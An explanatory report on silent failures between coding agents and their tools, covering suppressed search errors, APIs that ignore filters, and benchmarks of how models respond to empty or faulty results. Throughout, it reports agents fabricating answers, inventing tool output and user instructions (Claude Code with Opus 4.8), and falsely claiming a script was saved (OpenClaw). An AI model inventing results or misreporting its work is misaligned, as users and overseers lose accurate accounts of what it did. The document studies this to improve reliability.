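When an agent searches through the shell, its own command can discard the same information. Adding `2>/dev/null` discards standard error. Piping the output into another program, such as `head -20` to keep the first 20 lines, normally replaces ripgrep's exit status with that of the last program. The table shows what reaches the harness.

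| How the agent runs ripgrep | Valid pattern, no match | Invalid pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | Status 1, no text | Status 2, error message |
| With `2>/dev/null` | Status 1, no text | Status 2, no text |
| Piped into `head -20` | Status 0, no text | Status 0, error message |
| With both | Status 0, no text | Status 0, no text |

Either habit alone leaves one sign of the error, provided the harness passes it on, but together they make the two cases look identical. Bash's `pipefail` setting restores the non-zero status.

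Agents such as Codex search through the shell, and *Chapter 5* gives `rg --files | grep "pattern"` as a typical way for Codex to find a file by name. If ripgrep fails to start, grep receives an empty list and exits with status 1. This status correctly indicates that grep found no match in its input, but the project may still contain the file.

Truncation in the middle of a pipeline can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent runs `rg parse_config src | head -50 | grep loader`, and the line from `loader.py` is the sixtieth match. `head` drops that line, so `grep` returns nothing. Without the final `grep`, the agent would have seen 50 matches and might have suspected there were more.

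A wrapper can also discard valid results because of a minor error. Ripgrep returns status 2 if it could not read one file, even if it found matches in others. OpenCode's file-name search treated this status as fatal and threw away the valid paths, so one broken symbolic link or unreadable folder anywhere in the search tree was enough to make the tool return zero files (aaronkyriesenbach, 2026, *fix(ripgrep): handle broken symlinks gracefully in files() stream*). OpenCode's text search already handled the same status correctly. The proposed fix, from April 2026, is marked "closed" rather than "merged", so it is unclear whether another change repaired the fault.

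Crush, another coding agent, interpreted the exit status correctly but still lost matches. Ripgrep normally separates the file path, line number and text with colons, and Crush's wrapper split each line at those colons. A Windows path such as `C:\project\loader.py` also contains a colon, so the wrapper parsed `C` as the path and `\project\loader.py` as the line number. Since this was not a number, it skipped the match. Ripgrep could print the right line for `parse_config` and exit with status 0, and the model would still receive an empty result. *fix(grep): resolve Windows path parsing with null separation (#1095)* fixed this by having ripgrep put a NUL byte, which cannot occur in a file name, after the path.

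## When do remote search services report success and return the wrong result?

Ripgrep's exit status distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. Remote search services reply over HTTP, which has no specific status code for a search that worked but found nothing. Codes in the 200s indicate success, those in the 400s a problem with the request, and those in the 500s a server fault. An empty list of matches normally arrives with status 200, just as a full one does.

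In the HTTP standard, a status code in the 200s means the server received, understood and accepted the request. Many services send 200 even when they ignored part of the query or the search itself failed.

### Zero records or far too many

Remote searches often include filters, such as a job title or a range of dates. A badly written filter can remove every record or have no effect. *SilentProbe*, a study of commercial services that agents use as tools, found both problems in one service for finding people at companies. This service uses the term `vp` for vice presidents and writes a range of company sizes with a comma. All four searches sent to it returned status 200 with no error message.

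| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Records |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | None | 160,884 |

The service doesn't recognise `vice_president`, so that search returns nothing, as though companies of the requested size had no vice presidents. The hyphen in `51-200` made the service drop the size filter, and the search matched 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter. About 82% of them fall outside the requested range.

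According to the study, the inflated result is more dangerous because a careful user might at least question a zero. But an agent can notice that most of the companies don't match the search if each record includes the company's size. If the service returns only a count, the agent has nothing to check.

A model can't learn the right term once and use it everywhere, because different endpoints (addresses that each accept one type of request) can accept different terms. Another endpoint in the study returned nothing for `vp`, and the researchers could get only the seniority terms `junior`, `senior` and `executive` to work there. Models do better when a service follows a public standard. One endpoint did not document its language codes, but every model tested used the standard `en`, `es` and `fr` without help.

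### Why only some mistakes produce an error

Many services publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters they accept. If the schema lists the allowed values, software can reject any other value before the search runs, but it can't do this if the list appears only in a sentence written for human readers.

*SilentProbe* examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that software could check, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values. In 40.1% of the API descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in prose. A missing rule isn't always a defect, since a free-text search box has no fixed list of valid inputs.

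The researchers then tested live services from 27 vendors. For each filter, they ran a search without it, a search with a valid value, and searches with altered values such as synonyms, changed capitals or a different number format. They counted an altered value as correctly interpreted if it gave the same result as the valid one, and as ignored if it gave the same result as no filter. They scored 219 altered requests and set aside those the services interpreted correctly. Of the rest, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed without one.

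The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface. Monid's own software issued 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor, so the experiment doesn't show that the vendors would have rejected the same values. It is still good evidence that a validator catches mistakes when the schema contains the rules.

The silent failures did come from the vendors, but the figure of 44 out of 61 can't be generalized to all remote services because the sample covers only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, with which the researchers are affiliated. They also excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect on the results. Some of these may be filters that the service always ignores, so the true rate within the sample could be higher.

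The way a service describes its filters also affects what models send. One description of a department filter gave a single example, `executive`. In all 88 attempts to find engineers, customer service staff and similar groups, the models sent a term that the service did not accept. Even `human_resources` returned nothing, because the service's term was `hr`. After the schema was changed to list the accepted terms, none of 89 attempts failed.

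Models can also choose the wrong filter value when a service's description omits the right one. A car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and received plausible listings of the wrong kind. The study calls this a semantic downgrade. Comparing search results can expose an ignored filter, but it can't detect this problem because the service applied the filter it received.

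### Fifteen public research APIs

The commercial services in those tests mostly failed on filter values. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested wrong filter names. The researchers ran an unfiltered search, a search with the documented filter, and searches with two or three plausible wrong names on each of 15 public research APIs. For example, users of the gene database at NCBI, a US biomedical data centre, should select human genes by putting `human[orgn]` in the search text. One of the wrong versions used a separate parameter, `organism=human`.

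Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one wrong parameter name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200. The other five returned an error.

| API | Count with misnamed filter | Correct count | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 times |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 times |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 times |

The size of the overcount depends on the query as well as the API. An API that ignores a filter always returns the unfiltered total, so the 691-fold overcount means the correct filter would have kept one ChEMBL record in 691. A small overcount may do more harm, because an agent is less likely to question a result three times too large than one that is hundreds of times too large.

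API designers often deliberately make a service ignore unknown parameters so that it keeps working when a client sends ones it doesn't use. They call this lenient handling. But when the ignored parameter is a search filter, the service runs a broader search than the client requested.

The study also tested correct filter names with mistyped values, such as an invalid year. Europe PMC, GitHub search and iNaturalist dropped the filter, and Europe PMC's counts were 19 to 40 times too large. Five other APIs applied the mistyped value as given and usually returned zero results. The study counts this as correct behaviour because those APIs searched for what they received, but if the agent meant a valid year, the zero is still a false empty result.

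Some APIs also return fewer records per page than the client requested, without reporting an error. When the researchers asked for more than the maximum page size, six of the 14 APIs they could test returned a shorter page with status 200. For example, an agent that asks GitHub for 200 results per page receives 100, the maximum, and may mistake the short page for the last one. ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical studies, rejected the misnamed filters but shortened its pages, which brought the number of APIs with at least one silent fault to 11 of 15.

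The researchers chose the wrong names and values themselves, so these figures don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in normal use. But a mistake is often invisible in the response, so a harness has to send further queries to expose it, for instance by changing the filter's value to see if the count changes.

### Losses between the service and the agent

A correct response can still lose information before it reaches the model. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases and software. The paper counts any undisclosed gap that matters for the task as a silent failure, and it sorts failures by where they start.

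| Where the failure starts | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| The underlying tool | The search in ChIP-Atlas, a database of DNA-binding experiments, returns similar matches instead of exact ones |
| The API lacks a feature | KEGG's website can map data onto biological pathways, but its API can't |
| The API offers only part of a feature | BiGG Models returns no organism for a model, although its website shows one |
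| The wrapper lacks a feature | AMPSphere's API provides database totals, but no ToolUniverse tool does |
| The wrapper passes on only part of the data | A search of EMDB, which has more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 |
| The agent can't use the output | None confirmed |
| The agent misinterprets the output | The agent reads a score on a logarithmic scale as a raw count |

The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases across 15 databases and tools. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, followed by problems with search, filters and ranking.

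The 46% is the share of suspected failures that two of the researchers confirmed, not the share of tool calls that fail. A language model found the suspected failures by reading documentation and bug reports, and each test case targeted one of them. The audit also counts it as a failure when an API lacks one of the website's features, even though no search has returned a wrong result. According to the audit, its proportions are not representative.

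Two cases involving ClinicalTrials.gov are closer to the false empty results in code search. In one, the agent had to find studies with violations of a reporting law, FDAAA 801. It searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" and got nothing, because the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". In the other, the website showed "No Results Posted" for a study, but the wrapper returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, so the agent could not tell whether the study had no posted results or the wrapper had failed to retrieve them.

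### Errors inside successful responses

Coding agents also search the web to read a library's documentation or look up an error message, for example. Some model providers run these searches on their own servers. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that the API returns status 200 even if a search reaches a rate limit or an internal error occurs, and that the error appears in the body of the response. One response can contain several searches along with the model's answer, so a single status code could not describe the outcome of each search.

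| Outcome of the search | HTTP status | Content of the search result |
|---|---|---|
| Pages found | 200 | A list of pages |
| No pages found | 200 | An empty list |
| Rate limit reached | 200 | An error object with the code `too_many_requests` |
| Internal error | 200 | An error object with the code `unavailable` |

This format distinguishes an outage from an empty result, as long as the receiving software reads the content. A program that checks only the HTTP status misses documented errors and treats all four searches as successful. A program that collects only the pages also misses them and reports "no results" for the last three.

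In newer versions of the tool, Claude writes code that filters the search results before they enter its context, which saves space. A mistake in that code can discard useful pages after a search that worked.

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* describes a similar signal for partial results. If a query takes too long, GitHub returns the matches it has found so far and sets the `incomplete_results` field to true. If an agent's search for `parse_config` times out before the first match, the list is empty and this field is the only sign of the timeout. A wrapper that passes on only the list therefore gives the agent a false empty result.

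Other gaps in GitHub's search have no such signal. Code search covers only the default branch of a repository and files smaller than 384 KB, so it can't find a `parse_config` that exists only on a feature branch. GitHub returns an error if a query covers a single repository that the account can't access, but if the query covers several repositories and one is inaccessible, GitHub leaves that one out without an error message.

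A status code can also make a temporary limit look like a bad query. One vendor in the *SilentProbe* tests signalled its rate limit with a bare status 400, which normally means an invalid request, instead of 429, the usual code for too many requests. An agent that trusts the code would rewrite a correct query when it only needed to wait. The researchers slowed down their requests and repeated every one that returned an error in the 400s, because an invalid request would still fail after the rate limit had passed.

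### Plausible results that don't answer the query

Web search engines, like embedding indexes, usually return their best matches even when none of them answers the question, which is the opposite of a false empty result. The top result ranks first only because no other page matched the query better, so the agent has to judge whether any result is relevant, unless the tool replaces irrelevant passages with a refusal.

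*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 500 programming tasks, giving them a web search tool and a tool for reading pages. In one task, an agent had to extend siphon, a Python library that downloads weather data, to fetch data from all stations at once. The agent needed the source code of the server script that handles these requests. It searched for the script by name, but the search returned a user help page that said the service could be called with "just a timestamp". The agent took this literally and left the station out of the request. Its code missed special cases that the server script handled, and it failed the tests.

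The help page was genuine and on the right topic, so it was easy to mistake for sufficient evidence. In another task, an agent was working with repo-review, a tool that groups its checks into "families". The agent's query included that word, and the search returned the correct repo-review page first, followed by pages about "families" in Revit, a building design program, and RelativityOne, a program for legal documents. The agent fell back on a generic way of registering a plugin, which loaded the plugin twice and broke a test. Because the first result was correct, it is unclear how far the irrelevant ones caused the mistake.

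These are selected cases, and the study did not measure how often poor search results led to failure. Overall, web search helped. Chen and colleagues compared eight models with and without it, and the average score rose for seven. The effect was less reliable on individual types of task, where 20 of 32 comparisons improved and 10 got worse. Models that searched more did not consistently gain more.

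## What do models do after an empty or incomplete result?

A coding agent that receives "No matches found" may search again, use another tool, carry on as though the code did not exist, or invent an answer. When researchers broke tools on purpose, fewer than half of the runs ended in an invented answer. Plausible but damaged data misled models more often than an empty result did.

These experiments tested how agents respond to failures in database queries, file reads, web requests and simulated business tools, but not in code search, so applying their results to `grep` is an inference. The direct evidence on code search comes from user reports, which show that a given response occurs but not how often.

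### Seven responses

Researchers, users and developers have described at least seven responses to a tool result that is empty, incomplete or otherwise unhelpful:

- **Concluding that the target does not exist.** OpenCode's agent repeatedly claimed that port 9203 was not in the codebase after its Grep tool failed to find it.
- **Rewording the query.** An agent looking for `parse_config` might try `load_settings`. The agent that searched a chat workspace for an event tried more than one query before it wrongly reported that the event had never happened.
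- **Switching tools.** In one part of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the targeted call always failed with a "not found" error. Agents still answered correctly in 59% of these runs, which normally required another route to the data.
- **Answering from memory.** Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested models with tools whose results contradicted what the models had probably memorised. Some called the tool and then left its result out of the answer.
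- **Inventing a result.** In one Claude Code session, the agent described a long run of integers in the output of a command that had returned an empty list.
- **Repeating the call.** Some agents send the same failing request three or more times, even when it can never succeed.
- **Ending the turn.** According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes replies to a tool result with no content at all.

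It is hard to measure how often agents respond in each way, because judges disagree about what an agent was doing. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used two language models as judges to sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loops, drift from the task and fabrication. The judges chose the same category for 67% of the runs (κ = 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

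The same judges then compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. This time they agreed on 94% of the runs (κ = 0.91), so the outcome figures are more dependable than the behaviour figures. However, both judges were Claude models and could share some mistakes.

### Breaking real tools

The most realistic experiment used RetryRealistic, the test environment from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The agents worked with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a shell that allowed 24 commands, including `grep` and `find`. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranged from two to seven, depending on the task. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it.

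In each faulted run, the environment broke one chosen call. Three of the nine fault types were temporary (timeouts, network errors and locked databases), and repeating the call had a 50% chance of success. The other six persisted, so the agent had to find the data elsewhere or report that it was unavailable. The researchers ran four models three times on each suitable combination of task and fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

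| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. A model's rate of correct answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how it behaves when it fails.

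Both failure categories are broader than their names. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value, even one caused by an ordinary arithmetic mistake. "Honest failure" includes runs that produced no answer, for instance because the agent used up its 20 steps. Some honest failures may therefore be runs in which the agent got stuck and never told the user about the problem.

The rates also varied with the type of fault. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data, 16.4% with malformed output and 11.1% with a "not found" error. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

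The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their calculation supports this, but neither factor explains much. The fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the model for about 4%. Most of the variation comes from other sources, such as chance and differences between tasks.

### Partial data compared with an empty result

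Different faults affect different tools and tasks, which weakens comparisons between fault types. RetryRealistic therefore includes a second experiment that kept the tool, task and point of failure the same and changed only what the broken call returned. This experiment is the most direct evidence on how models treat an empty result.

| What the broken call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
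|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An empty result had nearly the same effect as a denial. Each row covers 324 runs (27 tasks, four models and three repetitions), so the gap in fabrication between the last two rows is only about 12 runs, which could easily be chance. The gap between partial data and an empty result is about 50 runs, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

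Models differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial, so a clear denial hardly helped.

The 19.8% figure may not carry over to code search. These tasks asked for data that the user expected to exist, such as a revenue total, so an empty result conflicted with the request. When an agent searches for `parse_config`, an empty result is normal, and the agent has less reason to doubt it. The grading would also miss the typical harm, because an agent that writes a second `parse_config` after a false empty result may never state anything that a judge could compare with a known value.

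*Fabrication After Tool Failure* also found that empty results were less harmful than most damaged ones. Each of its 1,024 test items requires one exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank balance. The researchers forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable data. Retrying or using a second tool could not help, so the only correct response was to report the failure.

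The main tests prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the data could not support or refused with a made-up reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances" when the tool provides them. They excluded 336 items that asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, because a refusal on those grounds could be true. Of the remaining 688 responses, 14.1% were dishonest, nearly all because they stated an unsupported value.

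| Result of the call | Status reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| The value replaced by `[REDACTED]` | Success | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value, such as `#Zx!!` | Success | 23.3% |
| An outdated or expired value | Success | 18.6% |
| The required field missing | Success | 14.0% |
| No data | Success | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 0% |
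| Timeout | Error | 0% |

Each row covers 86 items, so the rate for empty results represents seven responses. In some of this benchmark's fabrications, the model repeats the damaged text as though it were the answer, and in others it reads missing data as zero or "none". The second kind most resembles an agent taking "No matches found" as proof that what it searched for doesn't exist.

A user would have had little warning of these errors. Across 5,111 responses from all the prompts tested, the judge, another Gemini model, labeled only one as giving a value and cautioning that it might be unreliable. The researchers checked the judge's labels against a person's on only 30 items, so small differences between rows deserve little weight.

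Incomplete data produced the most fabrication in RetryRealistic but one of the lowest rates in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, probably because the two experiments left the model with different data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* removed the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. In RetryRealistic, a partial result could contain half the rows of a table, which an agent could still add up. One agent reported a total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct figure was $48,750.

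A truncated code search is usually like the table with missing rows. An agent that receives 100 of 140 matching files can count them, or rename a function in those 100, without noticing that 40 are missing. If the agent needs one particular definition and that line is missing, the case is closer to the bank balance with no value.

### Failures with and without an error message

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, returning an error status almost eliminated dishonest answers. With the main prompt, none of the 172 responses to a server error or timeout was dishonest. When the instruction to rely on the tool's value was removed from the prompt, 1.2% of responses to each of these faults were dishonest.

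*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in longer tasks. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking a stock price, converting the currency and sending the result by email. Each of its 400 tasks runs without a fault and under four fault conditions. The fault is either explicit, returning an error such as HTTP 404, or silent, returning a well-formed but wrong value such as a negative number of items in stock. Each type can affect only the first call to the tool or every call.

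To succeed, an agent has to repeat the call after a temporary fault. After a permanent fault, it has to use an alternative tool, or stop properly if the task has none. The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models completed with the standard prompt.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
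| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 37% | 23% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 42% | 42% | 19% | 3% | 2% |

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a recovery rate, which counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault. They report that this rate fell by around 37% under silent faults, and they attribute the drop to agents trusting corrupted output too much.

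Models in ToolMaze sometimes wrote several tool calls in one reply. The harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model treated the other calls as if they had run too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports finding and fixing this bug when reusing the benchmark. The bug may have lowered the original scores, but it is unlikely to explain why silent faults did so much more damage than explicit ones, since the same harness ran both.

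A third benchmark, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), provides similar evidence. It disturbed four parts of a tool call in 15,456 test cases: the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output and the environment the tool runs in. Across seven models, disturbed output was the main cause of lost performance.

The silent faults in ToolMaze were wrong values, not empty results. Models accepted errors as obvious as a negative stock count often enough to fail most tasks. A false "No matches found" contains no visible error, but it also gives the model no wrong value to pass to the next tool. Because of these differences, the ToolMaze success rates can't be used to estimate how often models succeed after a false empty search.

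Models don't always report explicit errors honestly either. In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long describes a user who asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, for a Python script that calculates statistics from a data file. The shell returned "python: command not found". The agent still reported column names and row counts, and said it had saved the script, which did not exist.

RetryRealistic also recorded fabrication in 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial, compared with none after an error in the bank-balance style of test. Its tasks had more steps and more data sources, which gave agents other data they could use to construct a wrong answer. It also included weaker models, and Llama-3.1-8B raised the average considerably.

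### Do agents notice and try again?

RetryRealistic proposes that fabrication happens through "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds the answer on it. Fabrication became more common when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning, which fits this account. They found little support for the alternative explanation that agents fabricate after several failed attempts, when they have run out of options.

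Their main evidence is how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed, in runs with persistent faults.

| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that kept retrying mostly ended in honest failure, but the link between retrying and honesty is weaker than the table suggests. Runs in which a call returned partial data were the most prone to fabrication, and they tend to fall in the first row because the call did not visibly fail. Among runs in which access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Retrying may therefore indicate that the agent received a clear error, without making the agent more honest.

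The runs with partial or malformed data are better evidence for silent ingestion. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether doing so helped.

ToolMaze provides further evidence that agents rarely question a call that appears to have worked. Its temporary silent faults corrupt only the first call, so repeating the call once would have returned the right data, but the four models in the table completed only 3% to 10% of these tasks. When the faults were explicit, however, Zhu and colleagues found that agents got stuck in fruitless loops of trial and error in the more complex tasks.

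An empty code search falls between these cases. The agent can see that the search returned nothing, which may prompt it to try again, but it gets no sign that the tool failed. With a broken index like Cursor's, repeating the search would return nothing again and might make the agent more confident that the code was absent.

### Answering from memory

A model may have an answer before it calls a tool. For instance, it might have learned in training where a popular web framework keeps its settings code, and rely on that after a search finds nothing. This could let the agent complete the task or send it to a file that the project doesn't have.

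ToolFailBench measures how often models ignore a tool's result, but only when the tool works. It has 1,000 questions on finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a different value from the one the model has probably memorised. If the model answers with the memorised value, that suggests it ignored the tool.

The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86% of these questions. Most failures occurred because the model never made a valid tool call, which happened in 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the model. Ignoring a result after calling the tool was much rarer, at 0.7% to 5.5% for 17 of the models, but the rate was 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30% for Llama-3.1-8B.

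Models added invented details to a tool's result even less often, at most 2.4% of the time for any model. Fabrication rates were higher in the tests with broken tools, which suggests that models invent far less when they have a usable result, although those tests used different tasks and definitions.

Soni did not test empty results, so the benchmark does not show how often a model falls back on memory when a search finds nothing. The rate could well be higher than in these tests, because the model has no returned value to use instead. The model's memory is also less likely to be right about a private codebase.

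### Turns that end without an answer

An agent can also stop after a tool result without telling the user anything. Anthropic describes empty responses of two or three tokens with the stop reason `end_turn`, which also marks a normal, completed reply. A harness that checks only the stop reason would treat the task as finished.

This happens particularly after tool results, but Anthropic does not attribute it to empty results. One cause is a harness that adds text directly after each tool result. The user then appears to speak after every tool call, and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. Another cause is a harness that sends Claude's finished response back without adding anything.

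Anthropic advises developers to send tool results without extra text after them. If Claude still returns empty responses, the harness can add a new user message such as "Please continue". Resending the same request does not help, because Claude has already treated its turn as complete.

An empty response can also break the rest of the conversation. In Shelley, another coding agent, a model ended its turn with no output, and the API then rejected later requests because the history contained an empty message. Zeyliger fixed this in *shelley* by inserting "(no response)", which lets the conversation continue but still leaves the user without an answer.

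### Invented tool output in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users reported that Opus 4.8, then a new model, described tool output that did not exist. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) summarises two reports from the public issue tracker. In issue 63538, some calls in a parallel batch were cancelled or appeared empty, and the model then invented tool output and an instruction from the user. In issue 63884, the model described results before its parallel tasks had finished. By 3 June 2026, the issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users.

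Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others, which then return empty results or a "Cancelled" notice. According to the summary, the model sometimes filled these gaps with the expected output, such as a successful command or a passing test. Users said the problem disappeared or became much rarer when they went back to Opus 4.7.

In these cases, the cancelled tool never ran, whereas a broken search tool reports that it ran and found nothing. If the harness returns an empty string for both, the model can't tell them apart.

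The summary's author maintains free tools for catching such errors and sells a handbook on the subject, so the page is not a neutral survey. The reaction counts show that other users were interested, but not how often the fault occurred. The explanation of its cause is the author's inference.

In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the software developer therealjhuber describes first-hand how an agent invented output for a command that really had returned an empty list. The developer asked Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to write notes for a fresh session and told it not to include any hallucinations. The agent wrote that the command had returned a long run of integers, from 404 to more than 1,000, although it had returned an empty list both times it ran. The agent found the error when it reread its notes.

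The same session included two false reports of a prompt-injection attack (text planted in a file to hijack the agent). The second led the user to choose an investigation before asking whether the attack was real. The session was very long, the harness had compacted its history several times, and some tools were behaving erratically, so it is unclear from this account whether the empty result caused the false reports.

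The agent also wrote that when a command returned nothing, it had reacted by sending more commands. This is weak evidence about its reasons, since the agent had just invented several events. therealjhuber found it more useful to ask the agent to show the command and its output, because this exposed every fabrication.

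## Do stronger models, better prompts or training solve the problem?

Newer Claude models do better on Anthropic's tests of honesty about tools. Models also fabricate less when they reason in writing or are told to be honest. But even strong models often accept a wrong result that looks plausible, and the training methods researchers have tested on this problem have helped little.

### A broken calculator

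*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) gave five language models 300 short calculations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a calculator's output for each. When the calculator was broken, its output had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. Models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than their best accuracy without a tool.

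The researchers then tried three kinds of help in the prompt: a disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers, a confidence score for each output, and a checklist covering the sign, size and digits of the number. The table shows accuracy with the broken calculator when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No help | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
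| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

The plain disclaimer worked about as well as the other two, although the confidence score had an unfair advantage. The researchers calculated it by comparing the wrong answer with the right one, which no real tool could do.

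When the models only had to accept or reject an output, GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 were right at least 89% of the time with every prompt. The warnings also made GPT-3.5 and Command-R reject many correct outputs. Models caught errors more easily in calculations they could do themselves. All of them caught far fewer errors when the answer was above a million.

Arithmetic is therefore a favourable case, because a model can work out that 120 × 131 must end in zero. It has no similar way to predict whether a private project contains `parse_config`. Warnings also had less effect in the study's second experiment, where GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged the output of an object detector and an action planner in a simulated household. The disclaimer changed their scores by more than two points in only one of eight comparisons.

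### Does a stronger model trust a faulty tool less?

Two years later, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models with three tools. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible error. For example, a web search might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current chancellor. They counted how often the error reached the agent's final answer.

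| Tool | Error in the result | Errors adopted | Errors adopted when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A wrong but plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second model that summarises documents | One false main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | A number up to twice too large or too small, half the time with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

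The first column of percentages overstates the problem, since people give a model a search tool so that it can learn things it doesn't know. The second column also includes some reasonable behaviour, because a model should let a search update its memory of who holds an office. But a model has no such reason to abandon a correct answer about a fact that never changes. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named the monkey Albert II after a corrupted search. Agents also adopted 12.6% of search errors that had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

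The researchers also ran part of the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted about half of the plausible errors overall, and 33% to 40% on questions it had answered correctly without the tool. These models resisted the errors better than the other 14 did on average, but not well enough for a user to rely on them to do so.

Larger models did better in some cases but not others. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 relayed 22.5% of the false summaries, compared with 61.4% for the 12-billion version. In code execution, however, GPT-OSS-120B adopted wrong numbers slightly more often than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B (58.0% versus 54.6%).

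Wang and Vemuri (2026) go further in *When the Tool Decides*, arguing that stronger models defer to a tool more. Their agent sorted scientific papers into 40 subject classes using a tool called a graph neural network, a specialised model that uses the citations between papers. As the agent's Qwen2.5 model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, its agreement with the network rose from 60% to 98%, with nearly all of the increase reached by 3 billion. The tool also offered a score that flags predictions likely to be wrong, but in 83% of queries the 7-billion-parameter model made a single call, read the predicted class and didn't request the score.

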